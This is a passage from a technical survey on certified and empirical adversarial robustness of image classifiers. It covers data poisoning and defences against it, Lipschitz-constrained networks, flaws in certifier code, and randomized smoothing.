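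*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends the equality to nonlinear scores, provided the loss is a convex function of the input. The loss of a neural network usually isn't, so only the inequality is certain, and the paper bounds the gap in terms of how far the loss is from convex. It also proves that the usual adversarial loss, where an attacker can move every input by up to e, never exceeds the worst case over nearby distributions. In 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers built on MNIST images, the loss under a standard attack came close to the bound. However, their weights were random, so the experiment provides little evidence about trained classifiers.

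The error rate has no such bound because each prediction counts as either 0 or 1. *The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2023) gives an exact formula instead. For two classes and any distance metric, the error rate under attacks shorter than ε equals the ordinary error rate plus the share of correctly classified inputs that lie closer than ε to the decision boundary.

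One can also train on the bound directly, by minimizing the training loss plus a multiple of the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this on a synthetic problem in which 10% of the labels are wrong and the smooth solution corrects them. The bound doesn't apply to this example, because it assumes that the labels don't change.

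### Small changes to every training image

Ordinarily trained deep networks are very unstable when all their training images change slightly. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used this to protect personal photographs from unauthorized training. They trained a network for a few steps, adjusted the noise added to each image to lower the network's loss, and repeated this until the network made almost no training errors. This kind of noise lets a network easily fit the labels without learning much about the pictures.

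Each pixel in the altered training images was changed by at most 8 grey levels out of 255, which people can hardly see. An 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) classified 94.77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on clean images, but only 19.93% after training on altered ones. Guessing would give 10%. In a face-recognition dataset with over 10,000 people, the photographs of only 50 were altered. The trained system recognized clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

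An attacker has to alter almost all of the training data, though, to ruin a classifier's overall accuracy. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was still 86.85%. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so the altered images were nearly useless but did no harm.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Chiang and colleagues found a simpler and stronger method. They trained a network on clean data, used it to turn every training image into an adversarial example, and kept the correct labels. With the same limit of 8 grey levels, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images had an accuracy of 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Training on images with random noise of the same size gave an accuracy of 90.52%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45% when they pushed all the images of each class towards one other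 class.

Huang and colleagues had tried adversarial noise on individual images and reported that it didn't work. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the difference between their result and Fowl and colleagues' to the number of optimization steps per image, which was 20 in Huang's attack and 250 in Fowl's.

The altered images mislead the network because they contain faint but useful patterns from the wrong class. A network trained on dog pictures that contain faint cat patterns, all labelled "dog", later labels unaltered cat pictures as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues gave each altered image the wrong label that the first network had predicted for it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

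The poisoned ResNet-18 correctly labelled 99.99% of the altered training images but only 6.16% of the originals, although no pixel differed by more than 8 grey levels between the two versions. Most of the originals are therefore adversarial examples for this network. If the network had been smooth enough to keep the same label within 8 grey levels of 90% of the altered images, it would have labelled at least about 90% of the originals correctly.

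Nearest-neighbour classification in l-infinity distance would have passed this test. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in this distance. After the attack, each original is within 0.031 of its own altered copy and at least 0.181 from any altered image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This result covers only the training images, not accuracy on new photographs.

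### Training against the worst nearby image

The natural remedy is adversarial training. At each step, it searches within a chosen radius of every training image for the change that raises the loss most, and then trains the network on the changed images. It's best known as a defence for test inputs, but Tao and colleagues show that it also works against small changes to the training images. If the attacker moved each image by at most ε, every original lies within ε of its altered copy and has the same label. The loss on the original therefore can't exceed the worst loss within ε of the copy. Averaging over the data gives

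loss on the clean data ≤ adversarial loss on the altered data,

provided the radius in training is at least ε. No Lipschitz constant appears, because the search takes its place.

The bound is useful only if training reduces its right-hand side. A practical search for the worst change may miss it, and the measured adversarial loss is then too low to guarantee anything. Low loss on the clean training images must also generalise to new images.

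A variant of Tsipras and colleagues' example shows how the defence works. The strong feature now averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, each of the many faint features averages 0.01 and −0.01, and all have noise of standard deviation 1. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.02 can swap the faint features' averages between the two classes in the training data. The best classifier for the altered data then gives the faint features weights of the wrong sign, and with more than 10,000 of them it does worse than guessing on clean data. Adversarial training with radius 0.02 leads a linear classifier to ignore the faint features and use only the strong one, which gives 84% accuracy however many faint features there are.

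Tao and colleagues tested the defence against six attacks on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8 grey levels. Ordinary training on the altered images gave accuracies of 9% to 61%. Adversarial training raised them to between 83% and 87%, about the same as the 85% it achieved on clean images. Adding random noise during training barely helped against most of the attacks. One of the most damaging attacks, which added one random pattern to all images of a class, was also the quickest to prepare. It took six seconds and cut accuracy under ordinary training to 10%.

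In a separate test with l2 changes of up to 0.5, the defender's best radius was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. A radius that was too small left the network vulnerable, and one that was too large slightly reduced accuracy.

The main drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy when nobody has attacked. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training reached 94.6%, over 9 points more than adversarial training. Fowl and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training works against their attack, with an accuracy of 83.01%, but objected that it takes a lot of computation and is far too inaccurate on large datasets. They cited a 50-layer network whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training, even with clean data.

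### Newer noise and newer defences

Later attacks were designed to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise that keeps the loss low even after adversarial training changes the images. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method does more damage than earlier ones, even against adversarial training. The theorem still covers any defender whose radius is at least the size of the noise, but defenders don't know that size, and a larger radius reduces accuracy.

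With the newer method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), an adversarially trained network reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points lower than with training on the original images. Adversarial training therefore no longer restores all the lost accuracy, though the paper seems to go too far in calling the resulting model largely unusable, since it is still right about three times out of four.

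In tests by Zhu and colleagues, nine kinds of noise reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 from 94.45% to between 9.95% and 24.17%. Their own method, which makes the network's internal features for images of the same class as similar as possible, produced the lowest figure. They also found that depth makes networks more vulnerable. Linear classifiers trained on altered images kept an accuracy above 30%, though their accuracy is low even without the alterations. Their explanation is that small changes to the pixels stay small in a linear model, while a deep network can amplify them from layer to layer.

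Defenders also use methods other than adversarial training. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) describes how purifying or compressing the images before training defeats earlier kinds of noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting from a network already trained on other data also helps. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. With six earlier kinds of noise, its accuracy ranged from 23% to 83%, compared with 84.10% on clean images, so some of the noise had almost no effect.

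This resistance wasn't guaranteed, and Li and colleagues overcame it in the same paper. They designed noise that ties the altered images to wrong classes, overriding what the network had learned about the images in pretraining. While optimizing the noise, they changed the wrong class in stages, from the one the network most easily confused with the right class to the one it ranked least likely. With changes of at most 8 grey levels, this noise reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40%.

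## How are neural networks made smooth, and how well does it work?

A deep network can amplify a small change in its input a little more at every layer. Designers make the network smooth by limiting how much each layer can amplify and training it to produce large margins under that limit. The best networks of this kind have a certified robust accuracy of about 82% on CIFAR-10, but only for l2 changes of up to 0.14.

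### Multiplying the layers' constants

If one layer has Lipschitz constant 2 and the next has 3, two inputs at distance 0.1 are at most 0.2 apart after the first layer and at most 0.6 apart after the second. For layers f and g with constants L_f and L_g,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this step for every layer shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, which is the bound Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its constant is at most 1, then the whole network is too, regardless of depth.

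The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Certificates based on the product would be four times too small. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for general networks.

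Designers therefore choose layers for which the product is nearly exact. Most often they use layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve every distance. Dividing an ordinary matrix by its largest singular value also gives a constant of 1, but it shrinks the directions that the matrix stretches less. If a direction shrinks by half in each layer, differences between classes along it shrink to about a thousandth of their original size after ten layers. They then contribute almost nothing to the margin, but the certificate is still calculated with a constant of 1.

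### Penalties, constructions and orthogonal training

The simplest way to control a weight matrix W is to add a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalize the squared size of WᵀW − I, which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right length on this penalty turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality at every training step, so they end up only close to orthogonal. Small errors compound across layers. If each of 30 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, the product is 1.35. A certificate calculated with 1.35 instead of 1 is still valid.

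Some penalties give no certificate. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add random noise to training images and penalize the network wherever its output changes too fast. On MNIST, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under a standard attack of strength 0.20, while the models without the penalty failed almost completely. They describe this robustness as measured, not certified, because a random sample can miss the places where the output changes fastest.

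The second approach makes it impossible for training to violate the limit. The layer stores an unrestricted matrix θ but applies an orthogonal matrix computed from it. To use the Cayley transform, for example, first compute A = θ − θᵀ, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped, and then

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Suppose θ has rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, −0.4). Then:

- A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0)
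- I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1)
- (I + A)⁻¹ has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8)
- W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

W is a rotation by about 53 degrees. It sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Changing θ changes the angle but never the lengths, so ordinary gradient descent on θ keeps W orthogonal. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices that exactly reverse some direction, such as a half turn.

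The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns A into an orthogonal matrix. With the same A it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, in the other direction. The sum is infinite, and stopping it after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 0.8%. Over 32 such layers, the stretching would reach 28%. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for this reason, a popular layer based on a shortened series can exceed its supposed limit.

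Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Making those weights orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform solves the problem by turning a convolution (one that wraps around at the edges) into a separate small matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. If all these matrices are orthogonal, so is the convolution. The network BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, does this with the formula

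W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the directions of V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 0), W turns (x, y) into (−x, y), a mirror reflection. The formula needs no infinite series, and a V with few columns saves time and memory.

The third approach changes the optimizer. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson store orthogonal weight matrices and take only steps that keep them orthogonal. In two dimensions, a rotation is determined by its angle, so each step adds a small angle instead of adjusting the four matrix entries separately. In higher dimensions, the optimizer keeps only the part of the gradient along which the matrix can move while staying orthogonal, then multiplies the matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix.

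Small steps reduce the computation needed for the matrix exponential. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt cuts off the exponential's series after the A²/2 term, which changes lengths by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. A LipNeXt with one billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

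According to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows how to take such steps directly on the weights of a convolution. LipNeXt has no convolutions and instead mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of its internal channels by one pixel. Hu and colleagues prove that this loses little within a single channel, because a convolution there preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign.

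### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of margin/√2, so a network with perfect accuracy and margins of 0.01 would have a certified radius of only 0.007. Brau and colleagues warn that training that ignores the margin produces certified radii that are correct but close to zero. The extent of this problem depends on the scale of the loss.

Most networks train with cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. With two classes it equals

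log(1 + exp(−margin/t)),

where t is a scaling factor called the temperature. At t = 0.001, a margin of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.00005, and training has almost no reason to enlarge it. At t = 1, the same margin gives 0.688, barely below the 0.693 for a tie, so training keeps pushing. A low temperature therefore favours getting as many training examples right as possible, while a high one favours wide margins, usually at some cost in accuracy.

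Subtracting an offset from the correct class's score during training has a more direct effect. Brau and colleagues give √2 × L × ε as a typical offset for a target radius ε. For ε = 0.141 and L = 1 the offset is 0.2, which is the most an attacker within that radius could reduce the margin. The correct class's score then has to exceed every other score by 0.2 before the loss treats the example as correctly classified. A related method, GloRo, adds a "not certified" class whose score is the runner-up's plus the same 0.2. An example is certified when this extra class does not have the highest score.

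Rewarding every margin without limit works less well. Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network is too limited to give all examples large margins at once, so enlarging margins that are already wide takes capacity away from other examples. Their loss gives an example less weight as the network becomes more confident about it. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for large margins and 0.284 with their loss. Even plain cross-entropy gave certificates far from zero here, so the warning about useless certificates doesn't apply to every network trained without a special loss.

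The Lipschitz constant can replace the temperature. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out that dividing the scores by t during training is equivalent to allowing a constant of 1/t. They choose the constant by aiming for calibration, meaning that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. After each pass through the data, their method measures how overconfident the network is and lowers or raises the constant accordingly. It settled on the same constant from four different starting values. Rescaling the scores after training would also correct the confidence, but it would leave every certificate unchanged. Calibration is a sensible default, though someone who expects attacks may well want a smaller constant.

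### What the layers can represent

Even with a good loss, a network may be unable to represent the function it needs within its limit. Huster and colleagues showed this for the absolute value |x|, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. With ReLU units one can write it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For l-infinity distances, a matrix's Lipschitz constant is found by adding up the absolute values in each row and taking the largest sum. The first layer has rows (1) and (−1), so its constant is 1. The second has the single row (1, 1), so its constant is 2. The product of the two constants is 2.

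They proved that no arrangement of ReLU layers does better. For a function of one variable, the argument adds the sizes of all the changes in slope to the sizes of the slopes at the far left and far right. This total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for a straight line of slope 1, and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. A ReLU never increases the total, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's constant. A network with layer product k can therefore reach a total of at most 2k, so |x| needs k = 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a total of 20 and needs k = 10, although its true constant is still 1, so its certificates would be ten times too small.

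Huster and colleagues extend the limit to l2 distances by stating that a matrix's l2 constant never exceeds its l-infinity constant. That is wrong, since the column (1, −1) has an l2 constant of 1.41 and an l-infinity constant of 1. ReLU layers still have a similar problem in l2. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, and Brau and colleagues report that ReLU layers limited to a constant of 1 cannot reproduce |x| at its full slope.

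In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed replacing the ReLU with sorting. In the simplest version, each pair of values (a, b) becomes (larger, smaller). To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|. Both linear layers have an l2 constant of 1. Sorting does too, and it preserves the l2 norm of the values because it only rearranges them.

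They also proved that such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. The proof requires that the networks can form the maximum and minimum of any two of their functions, and that for any two inputs they can output any pair of values the Lipschitz limit allows. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for l-infinity distances and doesn't transfer easily to l2, which most certificates use.

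Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb showed in 2025 that ReLU networks can also approximate every such function if they have residual layers, which add a correction to their input. For a single number x, one such layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x). This is −x for positive x and x for negative x, which equals −|x|, and changing the sign gives the absolute value with a constant of exactly 1. Their theorem covers networks with a single output. A classifier of ten digits needs several outputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for that case.

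These theorems show that smooth networks can represent the right function, but not that training will find it. In 2018, Huster and colleagues saw nearly the same certificates on training and test data, a sign that their networks were too limited to fit even the training set. By contrast, the largest LipNeXt models overfitted on CIFAR-10 when trained without extra data. Making the models bigger raised their ordinary accuracy but lowered their certified accuracy.

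### Certified accuracy so far

As of October 2026, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing had the best certified results against l2 changes, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Among Lipschitz networks, LipNeXt appears to hold most of the records. The table compares it with BRONet, with all accuracies in percent. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and the last three columns give certified robust accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

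| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, extra generated images | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, extra generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
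| CIFAR-100, extra generated images | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100, extra generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet, extra generated images | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

At equal size, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet grows with the radius, from 0.6 points to 3.4. The much larger CIFAR-10 version gains mainly on unaltered images, where it leads BRONet by 5.5 points, compared with 1.3 points at radius 0.424. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 points over earlier work, but that comparison leaves out the BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt beats that network by half a point, with more than twenty times as many parameters but without the generated images.

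A separate LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet, certified 22.4% of test images, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison certified 14.2%. Training for the larger radius reduced clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. An older network shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. It has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.424 among networks trained without generated images, 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

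All these radii are small. A change of length 0.141 confined to a single colour value shifts it by 36 grey levels out of 255. Even a change of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, shifts each colour value by less than one grey level.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but networks trained this way resist much larger changes in tests. Brau and colleagues report that the best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved by a network trained on 300 million generated images. This was measured with the dataset's usual l-infinity test, in which the attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 grey levels.

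The 74% and LipNeXt's 81.7% aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of changes to an image. A change of 8 levels in every value has an l2 length of 1.74, about twelve times the radius at which LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 81.7%. At a radius of 0.424, about a quarter of that length, its certified accuracy falls to 55.8%. However, LipNeXt's certificate covers a change of 36 levels in one colour value, which the l-infinity test doesn't include.

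The numbers also err in opposite directions. As Chiron and colleagues explain, certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy at a given radius, because the certificate may understate the network's robustness. Measured accuracy is an upper limit, because the attack may miss an adversarial example. Measured accuracy has often been much too high. Khan and colleagues cite a 2020 study that tested 49 published defences with a stronger set of attacks. All but one did worse than originally reported, and 13 lost more than 10 percentage points. The 74% was measured with strong attacks, so a large drop seems unlikely, but it is possible. Better attacks cannot lower the accuracy that Lipschitz networks certify for small l2 changes.

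### Why attention is difficult

The attention layers of transformers don't fit into this scheme, because their standard form is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. For example, suppose a transformer's input is divided into three pieces, called tokens, with the values x, 10 and −10. The simplest attention layer replaces the first token with an average of all three, weighted in proportion to exp(x²), exp(10x) and exp(−10x). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. At x = 0.01 the average is about 0.67, so it has changed by about 67 times as much as x. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same change in x moves the average from 0 to about 57.5.

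The steepness comes from the size of the tokens, not from the softmax, the step that turns products into weights. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) found no larger value inside three image transformers.

Several replacements for standard attention have a limited slope. Brau and colleagues describe one that compares tokens by their distance instead of their product, although its limit gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites a recent attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and builds its own layers similarly. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt has the overall layout of modern transformers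 but uses its pixel shifts in place of attention.

### When certificates are false

A program that computes certificates can have errors even if the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three errors in the published code for GloRo. To exploit the first, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This barely changed the network's behaviour or its true Lipschitz constant, but the code computed a tiny one. It certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

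The second error was that the program certified any input whose scores are all equal, although the margin there is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third error was that the program rounded the Lipschitz constant down to 0 when the weights were very small, which made every certified radius infinite.

The code also used the power method, whose estimates are too low if it stops early. For a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the power method starting from the vector (0.1, 1) gives estimates of 1.04, 1.29 and 2.14 as it approaches the correct value of 3. Stopping at 1.29 would make certificates more than twice as large as they should be. Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, never gives estimates that are too low. For the same matrix, it gives 3.16, 3.009 and 3.00006.

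Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved with a program verifier that its code is correct. However, the proof assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, while real networks round at every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that this mismatch can make even the verified program issue false certificates. A network that rounds is not strictly Lipschitz, because two almost identical inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart.

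False certificates seem to pose little practical danger for normally trained networks. Murray found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. An attack on the certified test images found none at the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10.

Someone who supplies the network can exploit rounding to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. With exact numbers the two changes cancel almost perfectly. But in the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so rounding erases small differences between scores. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that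 the network labelled differently, so these certificates were false. With similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

Murray's remedy calculates how much rounding could change the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires a margin large enough to cover that as well. This rejected all the certificates known to be false and reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The experiments used fairly small networks without convolutions. LipNeXt is trained in a 16-bit format with much coarser rounding, and Brau and colleagues note that its constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. LipNeXt's certified accuracies are best read as results for an idealized network that computes exactly.

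### Segmentation and text

In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, for instance as road or pedestrian. Each pixel has its own margin and certified radius, but an attacker has to divide a single l2 budget among all of them. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses this to limit how many pixels an attacker can flip. The scores of different pixels are separate outputs, so the squared radii of the flipped pixels can add up to at most the squared budget. Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the attacker's budget is 0.25. Flipping the two pixels with the smallest radii uses at least 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 of the available 0.0625, which leaves too little for a third, so at least two pixels stay correct.

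The method only has to sort the pixels by radius. It computed certificates for street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels in less than a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable guarantees. The certificates are conservative because the method assumes that an attacker can change the scores of any set of pixels independently, which may be impossible for a real image.

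For text, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher replaced pixel distance with an edit distance in 2025. Ordinary edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Brau and colleagues explain that extending this distance makes it possible to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant, and one evaluation of the network then certifies a number of edits. Edits come in whole numbers, so a calculated radius of 2.3 protects against two edits and a radius of 0.8 against none.

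However, edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare "I am happy" with "I am sad". Changing that word should change the label if the task is to recognize mood, but not if it is to recognize sentence structure. A certificate that the label stays the same after this change would therefore be a mistake in the first task but useful in the second.

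## Can averaging make an unstable classifier stable?

Averaging can make any classifier stable, even a deep network whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. It works by taking a vote, either over many slightly different inputs or over many models trained on slightly different data, without limiting each layer of the network. A small change can flip only a limited share of the votes. On photographs, voting over inputs certifies larger l2 changes than Lipschitz networks do. Voting over training sets gives certificates against poisoning, though so far mostly on easy tasks.

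### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing labels an input by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It needs a classifier of any kind, the base classifier, and a noise level σ. Each noisy copy adds to every pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. To certify one image, their program works as follows:

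1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and notes the most common label, A.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for A.
3. From this count it computes a lower limit p on the probability that a random noisy copy gets the label A. The limit is too high at most once in a thousand runs.
4. If p is above 1/2, it returns A with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The second step needs fresh copies because A may have had the highest first count partly by chance.

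With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so no change with an l2 length below 0.64 can alter the majority label. The noise is far larger, with a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes drown out the small deliberate one.

### Why the vote is smooth

Suppose a share p of the noisy copies of x get the label A, and an attacker moves x by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves along with it, and the question is how far p can fall. Some points become more likely under the moved cloud and others less likely, and how much depends only on their position along the direction of the move. The share falls most if A's region consists of exactly the points that lose the most probability. Those points fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For such a region, the new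 share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

and for any other region it is at least as large. Φ⁻¹(p) therefore falls by at most r/σ, whatever the base classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, state the result in this form: the transformed vote share has Lipschitz constant 1/σ.

The certificate is then the familiar one for Lipschitz scores. If each class's score is its transformed vote share, the formula margin / (2L) with L = 1/σ gives

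(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the winner and the runner-up. For 90% against 10%, this is 0.64 again. Cohen and colleagues' program always assumes that the runner-up gets every vote the winner doesn't. If nine rival digits actually split the last 10% evenly, the radius would be 0.89.

Without the transformation, the raw vote share is still Lipschitz, with a constant of 0.80 at σ = 0.5, but it would give a certified radius of only 0.50 for the same vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can certify a larger radius than the transformed formula from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary could have produced the same shares and would change its prediction just beyond that radius. A real network may well be more robust than that, but proving it requires more information about the network.

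### The price of a vote

The method runs the network thousands of times per image instead of once. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Newer systems use fewer noisy copies of each image but larger networks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing with 10,000 copies.

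Using fewer copies shrinks the certified radius. If 90 of 100 copies vote for A, the lower limit p is only about 0.78 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38, compared with 0.63 for 90,000 votes out of 100,000. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius has a maximum, because a finite sample cannot show that p equals 1. This maximum is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000.

Predicting a label without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, although the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. Within the certified radius, an attacker can't change the majority label but may be able to push the vote close enough to a tie that the program usually abstains.

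The guarantee also holds only with high probability. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be expected to be wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. The rate can be lowered without extra noisy copies by accepting a slightly smaller radius. If the winning class gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes, allowing only one failure in a million reduces the radius from about 0.632 to 0.628. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they argue that lowering the rate takes significantly more copies.

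Discarding some of the noisy copies before the vote, for example those on which the network isn't confident, is a less obvious danger. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then give false certificates. Suppose a filter keeps one copy in ten, and 90% of the kept copies vote for A and the rest for B. Putting 90% into the formula gives a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. But the proof applies to shares of all the copies, and only 9% of them were kept and voted for A, while 1% were kept and voted for B. These shares give a radius of 0.25. For a confidence filter that other researchers had released, Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the radii given by the incorrect calculation. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem but makes the certified radius smaller.

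### Networks that can read through noise

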